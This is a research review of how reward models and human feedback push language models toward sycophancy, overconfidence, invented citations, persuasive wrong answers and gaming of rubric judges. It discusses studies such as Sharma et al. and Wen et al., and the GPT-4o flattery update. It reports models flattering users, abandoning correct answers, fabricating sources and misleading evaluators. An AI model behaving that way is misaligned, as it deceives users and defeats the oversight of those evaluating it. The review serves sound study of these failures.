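Perez, Ringer and colleagues found early evidence of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave models prompts that described a user with certain views on politics, philosophy or language research, followed by a multiple-choice question on which people disagree. Models tended to choose the answer that fitted the user's views. Large pretrained models already did this, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

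*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary tasks than giving opinions, and most of these tasks had a right answer. The rice example above is a GPT-4 answer from these tests. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong guess from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics solutions that the user claimed to like or to have written. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it under the wrong name, although they could identify the real author when asked.

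All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so these tests can't show whether the feedback caused the behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, it measured the model's lead, which is how strongly the model preferred its own answer to another option, and the push, which is how much of that lead disappeared when someone endorsed the other option.

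A model can switch to the endorsed option only if the claim shifts its log-odds by at least the lead its original answer had over that option. Suppose a claim reduces this lead by 2 points of log-odds in both a base model and its trained descendant. If the base model's lead was 1 and the descendant's was 5, only the base model changes its answer, although the claim moved both equally. Training after the web-text stage increased the lead in every model, so counting changed answers makes the trained models look less open to influence than they are.

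Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by push. A professor's endorsement generally moved the base models more than an endorsement from a stranger who is usually wrong, and this order mostly held after later training. Much of the effect did not require authority, since a sentence that only mentioned an option as one of those listed had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement.

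The tendency to give up an answer when challenged, by contrast, came from training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, but every trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base. The released models gave up 6–52% of correct answers even on the fifth of questions where the correct answer had the largest lead over the alternatives. When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, the trained models switched to it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

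This doesn't mean preference training caused the problem. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. The experiments also used only a single letter from each answer, so models that reason before answering might behave differently. The distinction between the two behaviours doesn't explain why Perez and nostalgebraist disagreed, since both used opinions stated in the prompt.

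### What raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters reward agreement, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and matching the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held fixed. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

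Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raising that chance from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a gap of that size is enough to multiply the odds of the behaviour by 11.

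A preference for agreement is a problem only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge whether the user's claim was correct and then rate how far each answer endorsed it. They applied this method to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

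| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin for agreement, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin for agreement, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The margin is the first row minus the third, in percentage points, for each kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. That seems right for the overall figures, since much of the preference is for agreeing with users who are correct. The Arena votes on invalid moral claims are more worrying, although that figure may be based on little more than 100 pairs. The researchers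 also point out that a reward model could learn from the valid claims to reward agreement, and then reward it for invalid claims too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues found social sycophancy significantly more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, but that the differences were small.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO against judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points relative to suppressing them. The researchers had chosen the values because they tended to favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

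Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions, where agreement was clearly wrong. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the model's bias toward agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation, while the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

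Crowd workers who judged the same kind of pairs also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconception themselves and had no fact-checking tools, so some probably chose the false answer because they believed it.

### From rater bias to a reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when preferences like these produce a reward model that favours agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and pair each answer that agrees, y₁, with each answer that corrects the user, y₀. Their measure of rater bias is

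B = average of log [P(y₁ preferred) / P(y₀ preferred)]

over pairs drawn from the base policy. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, each log-odds equals a difference in reward. B is then the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. With unlimited data, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive, and light optimisation then makes agreement more common.

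How often agreement wins doesn't determine the sign of B. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09 (0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.6 for the absurd ones), so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score.

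Real choices don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. For such cases, Shapira and colleagues prove that

average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 20% and 80% and the average error is two percentage points, the correction term is 0.125. A steady 55% preference for agreement gives B = 0.2, so the learned reward would still favour agreement.

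Raters might favor agreement because they like supportive answers or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent rating does. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and their preference for agreement on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. However, Arena also differs from the other datasets in its prompts, models and instructions, which could also explain this preference.

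### When optimisation increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took prompts from the tests by Sharma and colleagues and instructed models to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for about 30–40%.

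The researchers then used best-of-N with a separate policy. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the rest. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from, though the researchers compared only one pair of models.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain. Telling a model to support the user changes its tone as well as its conclusion, and the experiment didn't control for length or warmth. Some prompts also contained no false belief. In one of the paper's three randomly chosen examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

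Optimisation also had mixed effects in experiments by Sharma and colleagues. They drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and used the Claude 2 preference model to pick one. As the number of answers rose, the selected answers agreed less with users' wrong guesses and repeated fewer of their mistaken poem attributions. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated more of the mistaken attributions, and its feedback on users' work became more biased towards what they wanted to hear.

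The same behaviour therefore changed in opposite directions in two experiments that used the same preference model. This can happen because the preference model's effect depends on which answers the policy generates and which prompts it trains on, and both differed between the experiments. The policy was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages had contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the preference model had strongly discouraged it, but the sycophancy remained.

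A reward can also reduce sycophancy and still leave a lot of it. The researchers told a policy to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best one. It picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, whereas an ideal judge that always preferred the truth had to accept one only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model picked a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available. Its choices became less sycophantic when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it scored.

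### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA, with λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

Here A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting answers. If agreement adds 0.5 points to answers that are otherwise equal, λ is 0.5 at any β. In the earlier example, where training raised a behaviour from 30% to 76%, this penalty would keep it at 30%.

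The penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief. Among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the base policy does, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the one that ordinary training would have produced. The odds between any two corrections stay the same as under ordinary training, so the penalty doesn't weaken the preference for a clear correction over a muddled one.

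But "minimal" does not describe how much sycophancy remains. If the base policy endorses a misconception in 60% of its answers, the corrected policy may endorse it just as often. This matters because Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt.

The penalty also requires the developer to know which users are wrong, since otherwise it would penalize agreement with users who are right. Computing a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of compute, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one λ for all prompts with false beliefs, which limits agreement only on average. Both versions need a program or model to detect agreement, and a policy could learn to support the user's belief by leaving out information in ways the detector misses.

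Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with their penalty. The closest test they cite is by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### How current reward models do

Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models discussed earlier on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. As in the test described earlier, the user suggests an answer to a question that the model gets right unaided. They tried both wrong and right suggestions.

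| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal model would follow 0% of the wrong suggestions (first column) and 100% of the right ones (second column). DeBERTa's figures look more like confusion than deference, because it had originally chosen the right answer to all of these questions but dropped it 40% of the time after the user suggested it. AllenAI's model is the clearest case of deference, because it followed almost every right suggestion and most of the wrong ones. A policy trained against it could often gain reward by adopting the user's mistake.

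Fein and colleagues also tried removing the internal direction that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers. Removing a direction in this way had worked for length. The table below shows three of the results. The last column covers questions the reward model had got wrong on its own, where following the user would have helped.

| Reward model and test | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a helpful suggestion |
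| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench reasoning | 36.5% to 16.0% | 57.0% to 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU knowledge | 50.0% to 36.2% | 82.6% to 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K mathematics | 75.6% to 88.7% | 96.3% to 27.6% |

On the first two tests, the correction made the reward models ignore users more, including users who were right. On the third, it also increased agreement with wrong answers. The models seem to represent justified and unjustified agreement similarly, so removing a single direction can't separate them.

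### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattery to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

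A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

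OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a hypothetical example illustrates how this could happen. Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's primary reward by 0.3 points and raises its reward from user ratings by 0.5 points. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, flattery lowers the total by 0.22 points. If the two rewards have equal weight, flattery raises the total by 0.10 points, so the policy learns to flatter even though only the weights have changed.

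OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good before the launch, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk. It launched the model despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

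The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because, like the new reward, it relied on users' approval. The thumbs-up ratings also came from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

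OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later evidence supports a link between memory and sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points, with no further training.

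### When a model should defer

A model that never changed its answer would pass many sycophancy tests, but it would also fail to correct real mistakes that users pointed out. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to false beliefs is a failure of the generally useful ability to revise an answer when new information arrives. On this view, the model errs by giving an unsupported claim too much weight.

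One study tested four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on difficult multiple-choice questions. The prompts attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. The models adopted that answer more often when it came from a user than from a neutral third party, but they did so much more often when it came from an expert, reference work or lookup tool. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

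The models that resisted users' suggestions also resisted those from a trustworthy source. In a test where half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far better if judged only by how often it gives in to users, but it also turned down many corrections that it should have accepted. Prompts that warned against sycophancy had the same side effect, even when they mentioned only the user.

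Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also varied whether they told the models that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user's false belief, which the researchers take as evidence against approval-seeking. It is weaker evidence against training as the cause, because a model that was rewarded for agreeing may keep agreeing whoever it is told will read the answer.

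## Confidence, invented support and persuasive errors

A person who doesn't know the answer to a question has to judge a reply by other signs, such as how confident it sounds, whether it cites a source and whether its argument holds together. Correct answers often have these signs, but a policy can also produce wrong answers that have them, which raises the learned reward without making the answers more accurate.

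### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They told the models that answers should come with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then made two copies of each answer in *RewardBench*. One copy ended with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. ArmoRM and a DPO-trained Tülu 2 model, which has an implicit reward, consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse of two answers had the high confidence score and the better one the low score, both models chose the worse answer much more often than without scores.

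Policies also state higher confidence after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards. In a larger set of experiments, ordinary PPO generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that claims 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 30 points.

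The reward models' preference for high confidence scores probably didn't cause this directly, because the prompts in the ordinary PPO runs didn't ask for any. The reward models may have favoured an assertive tone, which carried over to the confidence scores. Training may also have made the policy's answers more uniform, which may have raised its stated confidence.

Leng and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the reward. They fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence on answers raters preferred and low confidence on answers they rejected. They then trained policies on prompts that sometimes asked for a confidence score. These policies were better calibrated than policies trained on the same prompts with the original reward model, so the reward affects stated confidence. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, calibration error was 6.44 points lower than with ordinary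 PPO, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

Their other method keeps the original reward model but changes how training uses its score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below the average, the signs reverse.

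Neither method checks facts. The first treats the raters' choice as a sign that an answer is right, and the second treats a high learned reward as that sign. If raters preferred a false answer because it agreed with them, both methods would teach the policy to state it more confidently.

### How a reward should treat hedging

Fein and colleagues set out how an unbiased reward model should rank direct and hedged answers, provided it is capable of the task:

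r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

Five reward models scored "The answer is …" against "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Overall, all five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception on an individual dataset was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of general knowledge questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

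| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer, range over four datasets | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

The average loss of accuracy was 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B gave a hedged correct answer a higher reward than a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

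The preference for directness hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On mathematics, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 100% of the questions it had answered correctly and 99.7% of those it had answered incorrectly. After Fein and colleagues removed the internal direction for hedging, those figures fell to 73.6% and 60.8%. The accuracy penalty for hedging shrank to less than four points in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

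The same technique worked less consistently on explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had answered correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, the correction removed much of the useful information about correctness that the preferences had contained.

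Few people would defend ranking a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one, but other parts of the ranking are open to dispute. It depends on whether an answer turned out to be right, so a lucky guess stated directly ranks above an honest "I think so" that is also right. Over many questions, the ranking can still teach a policy to hedge when it is unsure, but how unsure it must be depends on the sizes of the rewards, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose a hedged answer earns 0.7 points if right and 0.3 if wrong, and a direct answer earns 1 point if right and 0 if wrong. The policy then does best to answer directly whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a direct wrong answer loses a point instead, the threshold rises to 81%. Both sets of rewards follow the ranking, but the higher threshold is probably more important for a medical chatbot than for one that answers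 trivia questions.

A hedge is also useful only if it helps readers tell which answers to check. A policy that opens every answer with "I'm not entirely sure" would avoid the lowest rank whenever it was wrong, without giving readers that help. In the experiment, the researchers added the hedge whether or not there was any real doubt, so a reward model might reasonably penalize it on a simple sum.

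The ranking also omits "I don't know". That response is often better than a hedged guess when the reader can look up the answer, though a guess that is right 60% of the time may be worth having when they can't.

### Why a model might guess

Reward models that favour confidence could encourage a policy to guess instead of answering "I don't know", but so could a reward that only counts correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so training favours guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Developers may also differ in how they train models to decline. How often a finished model guesses therefore doesn't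 identify the cause. Separating these causes would require training the same model with different rewards.

### Invented sources

A made-up court case looks as authoritative as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. A reward model that is given only the question and the answer can't look it up either, although it may recognise famous works. If raters like answers with sources and seldom check those sources, a policy can gain reward by inventing them.

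Naboulsi tested this explanation on invented citations. The experiment used 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open models answered them, made up of three base models and three later training stages of each. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its sources didn't exist or didn't support the claim.

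| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations made the trained models much more likely to invent them. Length explains only part of this, because their fabrication rate was 28.4 points lower when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. Base models often gave no citations at all, so their low figures don't show that they are more careful. Only 5% of one base model's answers contained any citations, compared with 76% for its final version.

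Most of the increase in fabrication came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and the rate then levelled off, so learned rewards don't easily explain it. Preference training did increase the number of citations. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO raised it from 0.89 to 1.37 per answer. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

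Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions about obscure works, where a model is unlikely to remember the source but an invented one looks plausible. Instead, fabrication rose about as fast on questions about well-known works. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, since models that were only following the instruction to cite something would behave similarly. That seems right, because the experiment compares finished models without varying the reward, so it can't show how the reward affected their behavior.

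### False authority, broken reasoning and missing caveats

Liu and colleagues tested reward models on flaws of this kind, using the legal pairs described earlier. Three categories are relevant here. Flawed answers in the first claim fake or unsupported authority, those in the second leave out a required reasoning step or reverse a legal burden, and those in the third omit caveats that the good answer included. The table shows how often eight reward models scored the good answer higher.

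| Reward model | False authority | Broken reasoning | Missing caveats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 56.6% | 73.6% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 89.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 55.1% | 83.6% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 78.3% | 89.3% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 83.8% | 79.3% | 57.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 72.2% | 84.3% | 62.9% |
| FsfairX 8B | 81.3% | 78.6% | 40.0% |
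| InternLM2 20B | 83.8% | 80.7% | 77.1% |

The reward models made errors most often when an answer left out caveats. GRM scored the answer without caveats higher in almost four out of five pairs. This fits the results on hedging, but leaving out a legal caveat does more harm because the caveat is often part of the answer. For example, a tenant who reads that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days needs to know if the rule has an exception for unpaid rent.

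Larger reward models weren't reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did worse on false authority than the 1.8-billion-parameter version. Length doesn't explain the failures, since the flawed legal answers had on average only 1% more words than the good ones. A preference for GPT-5-mini's wording could explain some of them, because GPT-5-mini rewrote only the flawed answers.

A reward model that chooses correctly in 80% of these pairs may still be easy to exploit. The benchmark includes only one flawed version of each answer, whereas a policy in training tries many and learns from those that score well. However, the benchmark tests only reward models, so it can't show that a policy would find these flaws.

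### Errors that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on a learned reward makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The experiments used two tasks with answer keys. In QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming benchmark, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average).

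The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For QuALITY, they tried a general reward model trained on Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

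They then hired 35 evaluators for QuALITY, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for programming. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced each answer before or after training. They had three minutes per reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgements.

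| | QuALITY, general reward | QuALITY, task-specific reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain that result. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. This wasn't due to less effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy.

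Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained policies persuaded people. On the reading task, both the trained policy and the earlier one made up evidence, but evaluators found the trained policy's more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained policy also argued consistently for its choice, whereas the earlier one sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

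On the programming task, incorrect programs from the trained policy had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which made mistakes harder to find by reading. Evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, yet its error was easy to find because the code was more clearly structured.

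As a control, the researchers rewarded policies for true correctness instead. Correctness then rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less. So the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, seems to have made the errors more persuasive.

### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment exaggerates it. They read the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY didn't receive the passage and so couldn't check an argument against it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. A policy that usually can't find the right answer can gain reward only by defending its guess well.

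Chandna and colleagues reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (36% to 70% in an appendix), whereas it did not improve in the original experiment.

They also restored the shortened passages while keeping the other changes. Accuracy then stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as it had when they reran the original code. They conclude that this run shows no reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition is too narrow to rule out reward hacking, because a policy can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat.

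Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also point out that common training software shortens inputs, and that they never explicitly trained or rewarded the policy for deceiving people.

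The reply is fair about the reward model, since real raters often approve claims they can't check, but it is weaker about the policy, because a developer who wanted correct answers about a passage would let the policy read it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also describes its training as standard without mentioning the shortened passages. The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers, but the QuALITY figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

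The programming result is less affected. Around a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is still unclear how much RLHF misleads people when the policy has the information it needs.

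### Why persuasive errors are harder to catch than padding

Persuasive errors are harder for raters to detect than padding. Anyone can count the words in an answer, and a reader who compares a padded version with a short one can usually tell that they make the same points. But people who approve a persuasive error don't know that it is an error, so the usual check on a reward model, asking people whether the answers have improved, gives the wrong result.

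As with the copied summaries, collecting new comparisons doesn't help, because the raters prefer the persuasive errors. Wen and colleagues point out that these errors can also mislead developers who read a sample of answers. Matched pairs work only if whoever builds them already knows which answer is wrong. General style corrections don't address the problem either.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect their policy's bad programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had identified the bad programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

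Wen and colleagues could measure the problem only because other people had already established the right answers. For each QuALITY question, three to five people had chosen an answer with no time limit. Most training prompts have no such answer key, and creating one takes far longer than the few minutes a rater usually spends.

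## Gaming AI judges and rubrics

Medical advice and explanations of research have no answer key, so a program can't check them as it checks the answer to a mathematics problem. For such prompts, developers increasingly use an AI judge with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

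r(x, y) = Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise.

A rubric for the earlier question about treating a cold with antibiotics might give 5 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work against colds, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for clear language. A reply that agrees with the user, recommends a week's course and doesn't say when to see a doctor earns at most 2 of the 10 points, a score of 0.2, however warm or confident it sounds. Specific criteria can therefore remove the reward for agreement and false confidence, if the judge applies them accurately. But an answer that meets all three criteria and also cites an invented trial still earns the full 1.0, because no criterion penalizes the invention. The criterion for clear language also lets the judge's biases affect the score, such as GPT-4's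 preference for bold text.

A rubric-based reward can pick up bias from the preferences used to set its weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that had judged answers under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. The problem was visible because the reward had a separate weight for sycophancy, which an ordinary reward model lacks. The proposed fix was simply to refit the reward so that undesirable behaviours can't have positive weights.

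### What rubrics leave out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with a strong judge. Three frontier models compared its answers with those of the model before training. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so weak judges misapplying the rubric can't explain the reversal. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

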